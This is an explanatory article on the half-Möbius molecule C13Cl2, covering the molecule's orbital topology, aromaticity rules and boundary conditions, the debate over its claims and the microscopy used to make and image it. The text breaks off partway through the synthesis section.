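# The half-Möbius molecule C13Cl2 and the quantum computation used to characterize it

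## The announcement and the chemistry behind it

C13Cl2 is a molecule with a ring of thirteen carbon atoms, two of which are each bonded to a chlorine atom. Chemists have made it only one molecule at a time, using the tip of a microscope, on a film of salt two atoms thick at about five degrees above absolute zero. According to the team that made it, some of its electrons spread around the ring through atomic orbitals that twist by 90° over each circuit, so it takes four circuits to return to the original orientation. The team calls this a half-Möbius topology, after the Möbius strip, a band that is twisted by 180° before its ends are joined.

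Rončević, Paschke and colleagues (2025) first described the molecule in a July 2025 preprint, *A Molecule with Half-Möbius Topology*. *Science* accepted the paper on 27 January 2026 and published it on 5 March. IBM (2026) announced the result the same day, stating in its headline that the company and its university partners had created a molecule and proved "its Exotic Nature with Quantum Computing".

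An earlier text of the preprint has nine authors and no quantum computations. It already contains the quarter-turn twist, the microscope images and a conventionally calculated orbital that matches the images. A later text has thirteen authors. The four new authors, Stefano Barison, Samuele Piccinelli, Alberto Baiardi and Ivano Tavernelli, all work at IBM Quantum and carried out the quantum computations. The abstract of the *Science* version, Rončević's *A molecule with half-Möbius topology* (2026), ends with a sentence about calculations on quantum hardware that the earlier abstract lacks.

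Igor Rončević, a theoretical chemist at the University of Manchester, and Leo Gross of IBM Research in Zurich conceived the project and wrote the first draft. Yueze Gao synthesized the starting compound at Oxford, where Harry Anderson is professor of chemistry. Leonard-Alexander Lieske, Florian Albrecht and Gross turned it into C13Cl2 in Zurich and took the images. Rončević did the conventional calculations with Fabian Paschke of IBM and Lene Gödde of Oxford. ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne were partners through Barison and Piccinelli, who hold second posts there. The University of Regensburg took part through the physicist Jascha Repp. In 2005, Repp and colleagues had shown that a scanning tunnelling microscope can image the orbitals of single molecules on thin insulating films.

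### Orbitals, spin and handedness

An orbital is a wave function for one electron. At every point in space it has a size and a sign, and its square gives the probability of finding the electron there. The sign therefore does not affect where an electron in a single orbital is likely to be, but it matters when orbitals on neighbouring atoms overlap. The wave functions reinforce each other where their signs match, so the electrons help to hold the atoms together, and cancel where their signs differ, which weakens the bond.

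Carbon has four outer electrons and four outer orbitals: one spherical s orbital and three p orbitals at right angles to one another. Each p orbital has two lobes of opposite sign, one on each side of the nucleus. Some of the four orbitals form σ bonds, which lie along the lines between atoms and make up the molecule's skeleton. Any leftover p orbitals can overlap sideways with those of neighbouring atoms to form π orbitals, whose electrons spread along the whole chain or ring.

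The number of p orbitals left over depends on how many neighbours the atom has. A carbon with three neighbours mixes its s orbital with two p orbitals (sp²), which gives three σ bonds in a plane. The remaining p orbital is perpendicular to that plane. A carbon with two neighbours mixes its s orbital with only one p orbital (sp). Its two bonds lie roughly in a line, and the two remaining p orbitals are perpendicular to that line and to each other. In C13Cl2, the two carbons bonded to chlorine are sp² and the other eleven are sp, so the π system has 2 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 24 orbitals and 24 electrons.

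An orbital holds at most two electrons, which must have opposite spins. If all the electrons in a molecule pair up in this way, the molecule is in a singlet state. If two of them sit in separate orbitals with parallel spins, it is in a triplet state. The same atoms can take different shapes in the two states. Rončević and his co-authors find that C13Cl2 is twisted in the singlet state and flat in the triplet state.

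Twisted shapes also have a handedness. A left-handed screw is the mirror image of a right-handed one, and no rotation turns one into the other. Molecules with this property are chiral, and their two mirror-image forms are called enantiomers, labelled P and M here. A flat molecule cannot be chiral, because reflection in its own plane leaves it unchanged. Evidence that C13Cl2 has two mirror-image forms is therefore evidence that it is not flat. It is much weaker evidence for a 90° twist, since many chiral molecules have no unusual topology.

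### Aromaticity and the counting rules

Benzene is the standard example of a π system in a ring. Each of its six sp² carbons has one p orbital and one π electron. Chemists usually draw the ring with alternating single and double bonds, but the distinction between those bonds means little in practice, as Ars Technica's *Quantum computing meets the Möbius molecule* (2026) explains. It is better to think of the six electrons as a cloud spread over the whole ring.

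A simple theory due to the physicist Erich Hückel shows why this makes benzene stable. It treats only the π electrons and allows each p orbital to interact only with its two neighbours. A flat ring of N atoms then has N energy levels:

$$E_k = \alpha + 2\beta\cos\frac{2\pi k}{N}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

Here α is the energy of an electron in an isolated p orbital, and β, a negative number, measures the coupling between neighbouring orbitals. For benzene the formula gives one level at α + 2β, two at α + β, two at α − β and one at α − 2β. Six electrons fill the lowest three levels, for a total energy of 6α + 8β. Three separate double bonds would have a total energy of 6α + 6β, so the ring is lower in energy by 2|β|, and all its electrons are paired.

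Cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbons, is the opposite case. Its levels lie at α + 2β, α (twice) and α − 2β. Two of the four electrons fill the lowest level, and the other two occupy the two orbitals at α. The total energy, 4α + 4β, equals that of two separate double bonds, so spreading the electrons around the ring doesn't lower the energy. The real molecule is a rectangle with two short and two long bonds. This distortion from a square pushes the two middle levels apart and lets the last two electrons pair up in the lower one. The team explains the twist in C13Cl2 by a related effect.

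In general, a flat ring has a single lowest level, and the levels above it come in pairs of equal energy, so a closed set of filled levels holds two electrons plus a multiple of four. Chemists call a ring with 4n + 2 π electrons aromatic (benzene has n = 1) and a ring with 4n antiaromatic. Chemistry World's *First half-Möbius molecule made* describes C13Cl2 as the first molecule that becomes more aromatic as it becomes less symmetric, a claim based on calculation.

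### Molecules with a Möbius twist

In 1964 Edgar Heilbronner, then at ETH Zurich, asked what would happen to these rules if the p orbitals of a large ring turned gradually, by 180° in all, like the surface of a Möbius strip. Two things change. Neighbouring orbitals now stand at an angle of 180°/N to each other, which reduces the coupling between them a little. And the last orbital meets the first upside down, with its signs reversed. The levels become

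$$E_k = \alpha + 2\beta\cos\frac{\pi}{N}\,\cos\frac{(2k+1)\pi}{N}$$

In a Möbius ring with an even number of atoms, all the energy levels come in pairs, including the lowest, so a multiple of four electrons fills them completely. This reverses the usual counting rule, making a Möbius ring aromatic with 4n electrons and antiaromatic with 4n + 2.

This does not mean that a ring with 4n electrons will twist. For four electrons in a ring of four atoms, the flat and Möbius formulas both give a total energy of 4α + 4β. For eight electrons in a ring of eight, both give about 8α + 9.66β. The twist lets the electrons fill the levels completely, but it also weakens the coupling between neighboring orbitals, which cancels the energy gained. Rončević and colleagues state that, in general, the Möbius form of a single ring with only π orbitals can be no lower in energy than the flat form. If a real molecule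 prefers to be twisted, the cause must lie outside this simple theory, and in C13Cl2 they attribute the preference to mixing between the σ and π orbitals.

Chemists needed almost forty years to make a stable example. In 2003 Dariush Ajami, Rainer Herges and colleagues used light-driven reactions to build a hydrocarbon with 16 π electrons in its ring, a 4n number. The product was a mixture of five isomers, including one with a Möbius twist and one without. X-ray crystallography clearly showed the twist, but the twisted molecule's aromaticity was disputed. Herges's group put it at 0.35 on a scale, calculated from bond lengths, on which benzene scores close to 1 and a ring with fully alternating single and double bonds scores about 0. Two years later another group, which included the theoretical chemist Paul von Ragué Schleyer, calculated a value of −0.02 from the same crystal data.

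A later twisted ring, reported in 2007 and built on an enlarged form of the porphyrin ring found in haem, can switch between a Möbius shape and a figure-of-eight shape of roughly equal energy, so C13Cl2 is not the first molecule that can change its topology. In 2022 Yasutomo Segawa, Kenichiro Itami and colleagues made a closed belt of fused carbon rings with a half-turn in it, and separated the left- and right-handed forms. Nagoya University's *A Möbius band constructed solely by carbon atoms* (2022) presents the belt as a step towards materials based on Möbius topology. Segawa, who was not involved in the work on C13Cl2, predicted in Scientific American's *IBM scientists unveil the first ever “half-Möbius” molecule* that C13Cl2 would have "a major impact on the field of molecular science".

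In both the 2003 hydrocarbon and the 2022 belt, the atoms themselves must follow the twist because the carbons are sp². Each carbon has one p orbital for the π system, perpendicular to the plane of its three neighbours, so the orbital can turn only if the neighbours turn with it. This twisting strains the skeleton, which is part of why these molecules are hard to make. It also makes the topology easy to check, because one can work out the direction of each p orbital from the positions of the atoms and add up the angles.

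### Cyclocarbons

C13Cl2 comes from a different line of research, on cyclocarbons, which are rings made only of carbon. Each atom in the ring has two neighbours and is therefore sp-hybridized. The ring has two π systems at right angles to each other, one with lobes above and below the ring's plane and the other with lobes in the plane, pointing inwards and outwards. Each atom contributes one electron to each system, and the counting rules apply to each system separately. Chemists from Oxford and IBM in Zurich made cyclo[18]carbon in 2019. Both of its π systems have 18 electrons (4 × 4 + 2) and are aromatic. Cyclo[16]carbon followed in 2023, and its two systems have 16 electrons each and are antiaromatic.

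In odd-numbered rings, the electrons in each π system cannot all pair up. Cyclo[13]carbon, for example, has 26 π electrons, 13 in each system. Albrecht, Rončević and seven colleagues made this ring in 2024, and eight of the nine also co-wrote the *Science* paper on C13Cl2. Both syntheses started from C13Cl10, a carbon skeleton with ten chlorine atoms. Removing all ten gives cyclo[13]carbon, while removing eight gives C13Cl2.

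There are two accounts of how the discovery came about. In IBM's announcement, Alessandro Curioni, who directs the company's Zurich laboratory, says the team designed a molecule, built it, and then validated it with a quantum computer. *The first “half-Möbius” molecule* (Rzepa, 2026) describes something closer to an accident, in which the group was trying to make cyclo[13]carbon and found under the microscope that an intermediate, C13Cl2, was lopsided. The shared starting compound fits Rzepa's account better, though the team could still have returned to C13Cl2 later with a design in mind.

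In 2000 Sonsoles Martín-Santamaría and Henry Rzepa, then colleagues at Imperial College London, published calculations on C13H2, the same ring with hydrogen in place of chlorine, and discussed it as a possible case of Möbius aromaticity. In their version, only two bonds separated the hydrogens on the short side of the ring. In C13Cl2 the chlorines divide the ring into stretches of six and seven bonds, and Rončević and his co-authors found that this near-equal division helps to stabilize the twisted singlet. They also credit work from 2018 by Marc Garner, Roald Hoffmann and colleagues on helical orbitals in straight carbon chains. IBM Research's *Quantum simulates properties of the first-ever half-Möbius molecule* somewhat overstates the novelty by calling this a form of matter that nobody had conjectured. Nobody seems to have proposed a ring with a quarter-turn, but the ring itself and the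 idea that its orbitals might twist had already been published.

### Why sp carbon makes a new twist possible

Take an sp carbon in a straight chain, and call its two leftover p orbitals p<sub>x</sub> and p<sub>y</sub>. They have the same energy. Rotate both about the chain by any angle θ, and the new pair,

$$p_1 = \cos\theta\,p_x + \sin\theta\,p_y, \qquad p_2 = -\sin\theta\,p_x + \cos\theta\,p_y$$

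describes the same electrons equally well. Nothing about the atom or its neighbours picks out one value of θ. In a ring the curvature makes the in-plane and out-of-plane directions slightly different, but there is still plenty of room, and θ can change from one atom to the next without any atom having to move. An sp² carbon has no such freedom.

Scientific American compares the shape of the pair to a cross, whereas the single p orbital of an sp² carbon is more like a bar. A bar lines up with itself only after turning 180°, so a closed ring of bars can have no twist or a half-turn, but nothing in between. A cross lines up with itself after 90°, so a ring of crosses can also close with a quarter-turn, with each arm joining the arm 90° around from it.

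C13Cl2 contains both sp and sp² carbons. Each of its two sp² atoms has one p orbital, and the attached chlorine atom and two neighbouring carbons fix that orbital's direction. Rončević and colleagues point out that the geometry allows the sp carbons in between to link these two p orbitals with orbitals that either run straight or wind. The energies of the molecule's electrons determine which arrangement it has. The arrangement can therefore differ between the singlet and triplet states, and chemists may be able to switch it without breaking a bond.

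The same freedom makes the claim harder to establish than the older ones. In Segawa's belt, the positions of the atoms determine where the orbitals point, but in a ring of sp carbons the orbital basis is partly a choice of description, and a theorist could draw a winding set of p orbitals on a perfectly flat ring. The claim therefore needs physical evidence of the twist. The team reports that the singlet's ring buckles out of its plane, with the chlorines tilted to opposite sides, and that one of its orbitals looks helical under the microscope. They see no cause for the distortion other than the electrons.

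The publicity conflated two questions about the evidence. The first is whether the measured shape and the imaged orbital require a basis that turns by 90° or merely allow it. The abstract of the *Science* paper describes the twisted basis only as "consistent with a half-Möbius topology". Rzepa questions whether the 90° figure counts the whole twist. When a ring coils out of its plane, the coiling can absorb part of the twist, so adding up the angles between orbitals gives too small a total. If that has happened in C13Cl2, the molecule could be an ordinary Möbius ring with half of its twist uncounted.

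Sources differ on whether the discovery required a quantum computer. Oxford Chemistry's *A molecule with half-Möbius topology* and the University of Regensburg's article of the same title (2026) contain the same sentence, which calls the calculations on IBM's hardware "essential for this discovery". IBM Research makes a weaker claim in places, describing the quantum algorithm as a complement to conventional methods. The nine-author preprint had already reported the twist, and a calculated orbital that matched the images, without using the quantum algorithm.

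## What half-Möbius topology means

The claim about C13Cl2 concerns its orbital basis, the set of atomic p orbitals, each with a chosen direction, from which theorists build the molecule's π orbitals. Rončević and colleagues infer from the calculated orbitals of the twisted singlet that this basis makes a quarter-turn over one trip around the ring. In the follow-up paper *Exploring pathways towards quantum advantage in quantum chemistry* (2026), Piccinelli, Barison and colleagues, who include much of the same team, note that such a basis changes sign after two trips around the ring.

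### Möbius-Listing bodies

August Möbius and Johann Benedict Listing both described the Möbius strip in 1858, and a wider family of twisted rings is now named after both. *The Möbius Phenomenon in Generalized Möbius-Listing Bodies* (Gielis and Tavkhelidze, 2021) constructs these rings by twisting a straight bar whose cross-section has rotational symmetry, such as a square, then bending it into a ring and joining the ends. In the symbol for the resulting ring, GML<sub>m</sub><sup>n</sup>, m is the order of the cross-section's rotational symmetry (four for a square) and n is the number of twists, each 1/m of a full turn. The bar therefore twists by 360° × n/m in total, and n must be a whole number for the corners at the two ends to meet.

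A flat strip has m = 2, and with n = 1 it becomes the ordinary Möbius strip. An arrow carried around this strip points the opposite way after one circuit and returns to its original direction after two.

The twist determines how many separate sides the ring has. Gielis and Tavkhelidze (2020) count them by how many colours a painter could use without crossing an edge. If the ring's cross-section has m sides and is twisted by n/m of a full turn, the number is the greatest common divisor of m and n, or m if there is no twist. An untwisted square ring takes four colours, and one with a half-turn takes two. A ring with a quarter-turn takes only one, because a brush that starts on one side covers all four before returning to its starting point.

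Rončević and colleagues use these bodies to represent orbital bases. The single p orbital of an sp² carbon corresponds to a strip, and the crossed pair of p orbitals of an sp carbon corresponds to a square bar.

| Body | Turn per circuit | Circuits to return to the start | Separate edges | Topology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GML<sub>2</sub><sup>0</sup> | 0° | 1 | 2 | Hückel | Benzene |
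| GML<sub>4</sub><sup>0</sup> | 0° | 1 | 4 | Hückel | Cyclocarbons; the flat triplet of C13Cl2 |
| GML<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup> | 180° | 2 | 1 | Möbius | The hydrocarbon of 2003 and the belt of 2022 |
| GML<sub>4</sub><sup>2</sup> | 180° | 2 | 2 | Möbius, twice over | None known |
| GML<sub>4</sub><sup>±1</sup> | 90° | 4 | 1 | Half-Möbius | The twisted singlets of C13Cl2, on the team's account |

The sign of n gives the handedness of the twist. The unfilled entry in the table, GML<sub>4</sub><sup>2</sup>, would be a cyclocarbon whose two π systems each had a Möbius twist. Chemists have also made molecules with three half-turns, which correspond to GML<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup>.

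### One p orbital through four circuits

Half-Möbius topology can be pictured using a ring in which every atom has two p orbitals, one perpendicular to the plane of the ring and one lying in it. The path around the ring can start at any atom, with the perpendicular orbital's positive lobe pointing up. Along this path, the orbital basis turns steadily by 90° per circuit.

After one circuit, the positive lobe points outwards, and the path has reached the starting atom's other p orbital. After two circuits, the lobe points down, and the path is back at the original orbital with its signs reversed. The lobe points inwards after three circuits and up again after four. In a Möbius ring, it would point down after one circuit and up again after two. Wang, Nasibullin and colleagues (2026) describe the same four steps in *The Topology of the Magnetically Induced Ring Current of C13Cl2*, but argue that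 chemists do not need the half-Möbius concept.

The turn in C13Cl2 is uneven. Rončević and colleagues place most of it in the shorter, six-bond stretch of ring between the chlorines. The basis turns by 90° − φ along this stretch and by φ along the seven-bond stretch, where φ is the sum of the angles by which the two carbon–chlorine bonds tilt out of the plane. They calculate that φ is about 24°, so the two turns are about 66° and 24°.

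The orbital basis also twists in the opposite direction to the atoms. In the P enantiomer, the rotation along the six-bond stretch from one chlorine to the other is clockwise, while the orbital basis is left-handed. In the M enantiomer, both directions reverse. The two twists also differ in size, whereas in the earlier Möbius molecules they were identical. A microscope image of the buckled ring cannot directly show the 90° twist of the orbital basis.

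### The boundary condition

To describe an electron in the ring with two orbitals per atom, one needs two numbers at each atom: the amount of orbital A in its wave function, ψ<sub>A</sub>, and the amount of orbital B, ψ<sub>B</sub>. Rončević and colleagues write the effect of one circuit as a matrix acting on this pair:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U\begin{pmatrix} \psi_A \\ \psi_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \psi_B \\ -\psi_A \end{pmatrix}$$

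The two amplitudes change places and one of them changes sign. Applying the matrix again gives (−ψ<sub>A</sub>, −ψ<sub>B</sub>), the original pair with its sign reversed. In symbols, with I for the matrix that changes nothing,

$$U^2 = -I, \qquad U^4 = I$$

The corresponding matrix is I for a Hückel ring and −I for a Möbius ring with two orbitals per atom. One enantiomer of a half-Möbius ring has the matrix U, and the other has its inverse.

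The electron still has a single wave function, with one value at each point in space, as in any molecule. The basis comes back rotated, so the coefficients of the basis orbitals have to change to compensate, and U is that change.

The matrix U determines the twist only up to whole turns. A basis that turned by 450°, or by 270° in the other direction, would have the same U and, with the same couplings between atoms, the same energy levels. U does distinguish a quarter-turn from a half-turn. *The first “half-Möbius” molecule* suggests that the ring's coiling might obscure a further 90° of twist, in which case the correct matrix would be −I, the matrix for a half-turn.

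### Which quantum numbers the condition allows

On a uniform ring, an electron's wave function has the form e<sup>iqφ</sup>, where φ is now the angle around the ring and q is a quantum number. The electron's angular momentum about the ring's axis is qħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. On an ordinary ring, the wave must match itself after one circuit, so q is a whole number.

With two orbitals per atom, the first step is to find combinations of A and B that one circuit multiplies by a single number λ. These numbers are the eigenvalues of U, and they satisfy

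$$\det(U - \lambda I) = \lambda^2 + 1 = 0, \qquad \lambda = \pm i$$

The combinations are A + iB, which one circuit multiplies by i, and A − iB, which it multiplies by −i. The wave's own phase over a circuit has to equal that factor:

$$e^{2\pi i q} = \pm i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = k \pm \tfrac14, \qquad k = 0, \pm1, \pm2, \dots$$

The allowed values are therefore ±1/4, ±3/4, ±5/4 and so on, all of them odd multiples of a quarter.

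The paper gives a longer list of values for q. Its Supplementary Note 1 requires only that the wave function repeat after four circuits, so that e<sup>8πiq</sup> = 1, which allows every multiple of 1/4, including 0, 1/2 and 1. The paper's conclusion likewise lists integer, half-integer and quarter-integer angular momentum as possible for the molecule. But the wave function must also change sign after two circuits, which rules out the integer and half-integer values. Integer values belong to Hückel rings and half-integer values to Möbius rings.

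The note says its treatment may be "(overly) simplistic" and refers to Supplementary Note 2 for a better one, but Supplementary Note 2 introduces U without deriving the resulting quantum numbers. The discrepancy doesn't affect the microscopy or the calculated energies, which don't use the list, but it does mean that part of the paper's conclusion is inconsistent with its own boundary condition. In any case, C13Cl2 is not a uniform ring. Its chlorines and unequal bonds mix waves with different q, so an electron in the real molecule has no definite angular momentum about the ring's axis.

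### The nominal Berry phase

A wave function can return from a closed trip with its phase shifted by an amount that depends on the path and not on how long the trip took. Physicists call this a Berry phase, after Michael Berry, who described it in general form in 1984. A phase shift of π (180°) is the same as a change of sign, so a Möbius ring has a Berry phase of π. A half-Möbius ring changes sign after two circuits. Dividing the phase equally between them gives π/2 for each, in line with a general formula that Rončević and colleagues suggest for GML<sub>m</sub><sup>n</sup> bodies:

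$$\gamma = \frac{2\pi n}{m}$$

They call the phase of π/2 nominal because it could be observed only through interference, which would appear only after two full circuits. Piccinelli and colleagues are similarly careful, writing that a particle with this boundary condition "could be interpreted as" carrying this phase.

A magnetic field through a ring also shifts an electron's phase, even if the field is zero where the electron is (the Aharonov–Bohm effect). The shift is 2π for each flux quantum, h/e, through the ring. A Möbius ring therefore resembles an ordinary ring with half a flux quantum through it, and a half-Möbius ring resembles one with a quarter. The resemblance is mathematical, and the molecule contains no such field. C13Cl2 is about 1.7 nanometres around, so putting a quarter of a flux quantum through it would take roughly 4,500 tesla, about a hundred times the field of the strongest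 steady laboratory magnets.

A phase of π/2 seems to conflict with time-reversal symmetry. Without a magnetic field, the equations for a molecule's electrons still hold when time is reversed, and the reversal turns a phase of γ into −γ. Phases of 0 and π are unaffected, since shifts of π and −π are both a change of sign, but π/2 and −π/2 are different phases. In *Möbius molecules and fragile Mott insulators*, Muechler, Maciejko and colleagues (2014) modelled a ring of interacting electrons with a magnetic flux through it and found that time-reversal symmetry can be defined only for phases of 0 and π, which correspond to the ordinary ring and the Möbius molecule. In a ring with one orbital per atom, a phase of π/2 would make clockwise and anticlockwise motion different, as a magnetic field does.

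The two-orbital description resolves the conflict with time-reversal symmetry. The entries of U are all real, and its eigenvalues i and −i are complex conjugates, so time reversal exchanges the two combinations of orbitals. It turns a wave in A + iB with q = 1/4 into a wave in A − iB with q = −1/4 and the same energy. The two combinations together preserve the symmetry, although either one alone would break it. Electrons in A + iB behave as if a quarter of a flux quantum passed through the ring in one direction, and electrons in A − iB behave as if it passed through in the other. A single Berry phase of π/2 therefore describes only one of the two combinations.

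*Negative Refraction Induced by Möbius Topology* (2015) analyses a Möbius molecule made of two parallel rings, A and B, in which the end of ring A joins the start of ring B. One trip around the molecule swaps the two amplitudes without changing their signs, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The combination with eigenvalue −1 behaves as if half a flux quantum passed through the ring, which shifts its levels until the lowest two coincide, and the other behaves as if there were no flux. In a half-Möbius ring, the minus sign in U gives two equal and opposite fluxes instead.

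Rončević and colleagues do not make this argument. They write that π/2 "would suggest broken time reversal symmetry" and that the implications of the boundary condition still need clarifying. They also leave open what happens in a real carbon ring, where orbital A on one atom can couple to orbital B on the next. By analogy with Möbius rings, they expect a strong response to an external magnetic field but have not measured one.

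### An idealized ring of thirteen atoms

A simple example shows how the boundary condition changes the energy levels. It is an original illustration and not one of the team's calculations. Take thirteen identical atoms in a ring, with two p orbitals each, and put 24 electrons in the resulting 26 orbitals. Let each orbital couple only to the matching orbital on the neighbouring atoms, with strength t (the size of the β used earlier for benzene), and measure energies from that of an isolated p orbital. The levels are

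$$E_q = -2t\cos\frac{2\pi q}{13}$$

The three topologies have the same formula and differ only in the values of q that they allow.

| Ring | Allowed q | Highest level with electrons | Lowest level with room | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hückel | 0, ±1, ±2, … | −0.24t, half full | −0.24t | 0 |
| Half-Möbius | ±1/4, ±3/4, ±5/4, … | −0.48t, full | 0 | 0.48t |
| Möbius | ±1/2, ±3/2, ±5/2, … | −0.71t, full | 0.24t | 0.95t |

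The Hückel ring has two separate copies of each level, one for each set of orbitals. The level at q = 0 holds four electrons and the levels above it hold eight each, so 20 electrons fill everything up to q = ±2. The last four go into the next level, which has room for eight. Its four orbitals have equal energy, so pairing the electrons doesn't lower the energy, and the ring has an open shell.

In the half-Möbius ring, each level holds four electrons, two in the wave with +q and two in the wave with −q. Twenty-four electrons exactly fill six levels, up to q = ±11/4, and all of them pair. In the Möbius ring, each level holds eight electrons, so 24 exactly fill three levels and leave an even larger gap.

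Whether a ring has a closed shell depends on its number of electrons as well as its twist. With 20 electrons, the Hückel ring would have a closed shell and the Möbius ring an open one. With 26, the number of π electrons in cyclo[13]carbon, the half-Möbius ring would have only two electrons in a level with room for four.

This fits the observed pattern of a twisted singlet and a flat triplet, but it doesn't explain why a ring would twist. The example assumes the boundary condition, and if the size of the gap were all that mattered, a half-turn would be favored over a quarter-turn. The gap is also exactly zero only because the example is simplified. In a real flat ring, the in-plane and out-of-plane orbitals have slightly different energies, which can separate the four orbitals that coincide here.

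### How C13Cl2 differs from the ideal ring

The real molecule has 24 π orbitals, not 26, because its two chlorine-bearing carbons supply one each instead of two. In the flat triplet, 13 orbitals point out of the plane, one on every carbon, and 11 lie in the plane. Rončević and colleagues find about 13 electrons in the first group and 11 in the second. Both numbers are odd, so each group has an unpaired electron. Joining the two groups into one system of 24 electrons allows them all to pair.

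The half-Möbius system is a single loop of 24 orbitals that goes around the molecule twice. The first circuit starts at the p orbital of one chlorine-bearing carbon and follows the seven-bond stretch, where the basis orbitals stay close to perpendicular to the ring plane, to the p orbital of the other. It then follows the six-bond stretch, where they turn into the plane, for a total of 13 orbitals. The second circuit passes through the in-plane orbitals of the seven-bond stretch, then turns back out of the plane along the six-bond stretch. It includes only 11 orbitals because neither chlorine-bearing carbon has an in-plane p orbital. The loop ends at the starting orbital with the sign reversed.

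The loop has two weak points, where the second circuit skips a chlorine-bearing carbon. Rončević and colleagues argue that the π system continues across these gaps by hyperconjugation, a weaker interaction that involves the σ bonds. In their simplest model, they represent it as a direct coupling between the carbons on either side, with a tenth of the normal strength. Removing these two couplings would split the idealized loop into two open chains, one of 18 orbitals and one of six. The electrons could still all pair, since both numbers are even, but without a closed loop there would be no boundary condition. In this picture, the half-Möbius topology therefore depends on the weakest couplings in the π system.

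### A property of the basis

Drawing a twisted basis on a flat ring does not change the molecule's energy levels. Suppose the pair of p orbitals on each of thirteen sp carbons is rotated about 7° further than the pair before it, so that the basis has turned by 90° when it gets back to the start. Orbital A on one atom then overlaps slightly with orbital B on the next. Including all these small overlaps exactly cancels the effect of U and gives the levels of the ordinary Hückel ring.

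The quarter-turn has physical consequences only if the couplings between atoms carry an electron's wave function from the in-plane orbitals to the out-of-plane ones over a circuit of the ring. On a flat ring they cannot, at least when each electron is treated separately, because reflection in the ring's plane reverses the signs of the out-of-plane orbitals but not those of the in-plane ones. The ring has to buckle before the two kinds of orbital can mix, which is why the buckled shape and the helical orbital seen under the microscope matter as evidence.

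Rončević and colleagues' simplest model offers less support. It uses a Hückel basis when the chlorines lie in the plane and a half-Möbius basis when they tilt, with the couplings set to match. Its orbitals resemble those from their more detailed calculations, which suggests that the half-Möbius basis is a good description. But the twist is an input to the model, so the resemblance cannot rule out other descriptions.

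A helical orbital is an electron cloud with a helical shape, not a path that electrons follow. In a stable state of the molecule, the cloud does not change with time. The full levels of the idealized ring also contain equal numbers of electrons with angular momentum in each direction, so no net current flows. News reports often described the twist of the basis as a movement of the electrons. Slashdot's *IBM Scientists Unveil First-Ever 'Half-Mobius' Molecule*, for example, reposted a description of electrons that travel through the molecule "in a corkscrew-like pattern".

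The basis orbitals twist by a quarter turn on each circuit of the ring, but any one molecular orbital may not. Chemistry World's statement that the ring's orbitals twist this way is therefore closer, but still imprecise. A molecular orbital is a weighted sum of basis orbitals, and its shape depends on the weights. In the calculations by Rončević and colleagues for the singlet, the highest occupied and lowest empty orbitals wind strongly along the six-bond stretch and hardly at all along the other. Wang and colleagues object that the phases of the atomic p orbitals are an unreliable guide to topology because in-plane and out-of-plane orbitals mix so strongly in the molecular orbitals.

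## Making and imaging the molecule

The physical evidence for the half-Möbius claim is a buckled ring and a helical orbital, both observed with a home-built microscope at IBM's laboratory in Zurich. The microscope can measure either an electric current or a force at its tip, so it works as both a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) and an atomic force microscope (AFM). The team also used the tip to make the molecule.

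### Scanning tunnelling microscopy

In an STM, a sharp metal tip hangs about a nanometre or less above a surface. In classical physics electrons could not cross the gap, but their wave functions extend a little way into it, so a few electrons get across. This is tunnelling. A voltage between tip and surface drives a net current in one direction, and the current I falls exponentially with the width of the gap, d:

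$$I \propto e^{-2\kappa d}$$

For most metals κ is about 1 per ångström (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre), so widening the gap by 1 Å cuts the current roughly sevenfold. Nearly all the current therefore flows through the lowest atom of the tip, which is why an STM can resolve single atoms. As the tip scans, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and the image is a map of the tip's height. At 0.4 picoamperes, a typical setting in this work, about 2.5 million electrons cross per second. That is one every 0.4 microseconds, which is long enough for each electron to pass through the molecule and into the gold beneath before the next arrives.

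The voltage determines what an STM image of a molecule shows. At low voltage, no electron has the right energy to enter or leave one of the molecule's orbitals, and the image shows little more than the molecule's outline. At a high enough positive voltage, electrons from the tip can enter an empty orbital. The current rises steeply, and the molecule is briefly a negative ion, until the extra electron tunnels through the salt into the gold. This is a negative ion resonance. At a positive ion resonance, which needs a negative voltage, an electron leaves the molecule for the tip and another from the gold replaces it. In both cases, the current is strongest where the orbital that the electron enters or leaves is densest. The salt is essential because on bare gold the molecule's orbitals would mix with those of the metal.

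### Atomic force microscopy and the carbon monoxide tip

For AFM, the tip sits on a small quartz fork that vibrates at its natural frequency f<sub>0</sub>. Rončević and colleagues kept the amplitude at 0.5 Å, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A force F between tip and sample changes the frequency. For such small vibrations the shift is approximately

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{f_0}{2k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}$$

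where k is the stiffness of the fork and z the height of the tip. At longer range, the tip and molecule attract each other weakly, which lowers the frequency. When the tip comes so close that its electron cloud overlaps the molecule's, the two repel, because electrons with the same spin cannot occupy the same state. This Pauli repulsion raises the frequency. It is strongest directly over atoms and bonds, so they appear bright in the image. In this work the tip scanned at constant height, so parts of the molecule that stick up towards it come into the repulsive range first and look brighter than the rest.

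A bare metal tip is a poor probe at that distance because it is blunt on the scale of a bond and tends to react with the molecule or pick it up. In 2009 Gross and colleagues at IBM showed that a carbon monoxide (CO) molecule on the end of the tip solves both problems. The carbon atom attaches to the metal, and the oxygen atom points down and serves as a small, unreactive probe.

The CO molecule can also tilt, which changes the image. Rončević and colleagues simulated it with a sideways stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre, so a force of 10 piconewtons would shift the oxygen by 0.4 Å. Near a bond, repulsion pushes the oxygen to one side, which makes the line over the bond look sharper. Tilting can also produce a line where there is no bond. The team faced this problem in one image of a flat molecule at the edge of a salt island, where a chlorine atom seemed to be attached to the ring. When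 they moved the molecule away, the chlorine stayed behind, so it belonged to the island.

### From C13Cl10 to C13Cl2

The starting compound, decachlorofluorene (C13Cl10), consists of a five-membered carbon ring between two six-membered ones, with ten chlorine atoms around the outside. Its outer edge runs through all thirteen carbons. Breaking only the two bonds that the five-membered ring shares with its neighbours therefore leaves a single ring of thirteen carbons.

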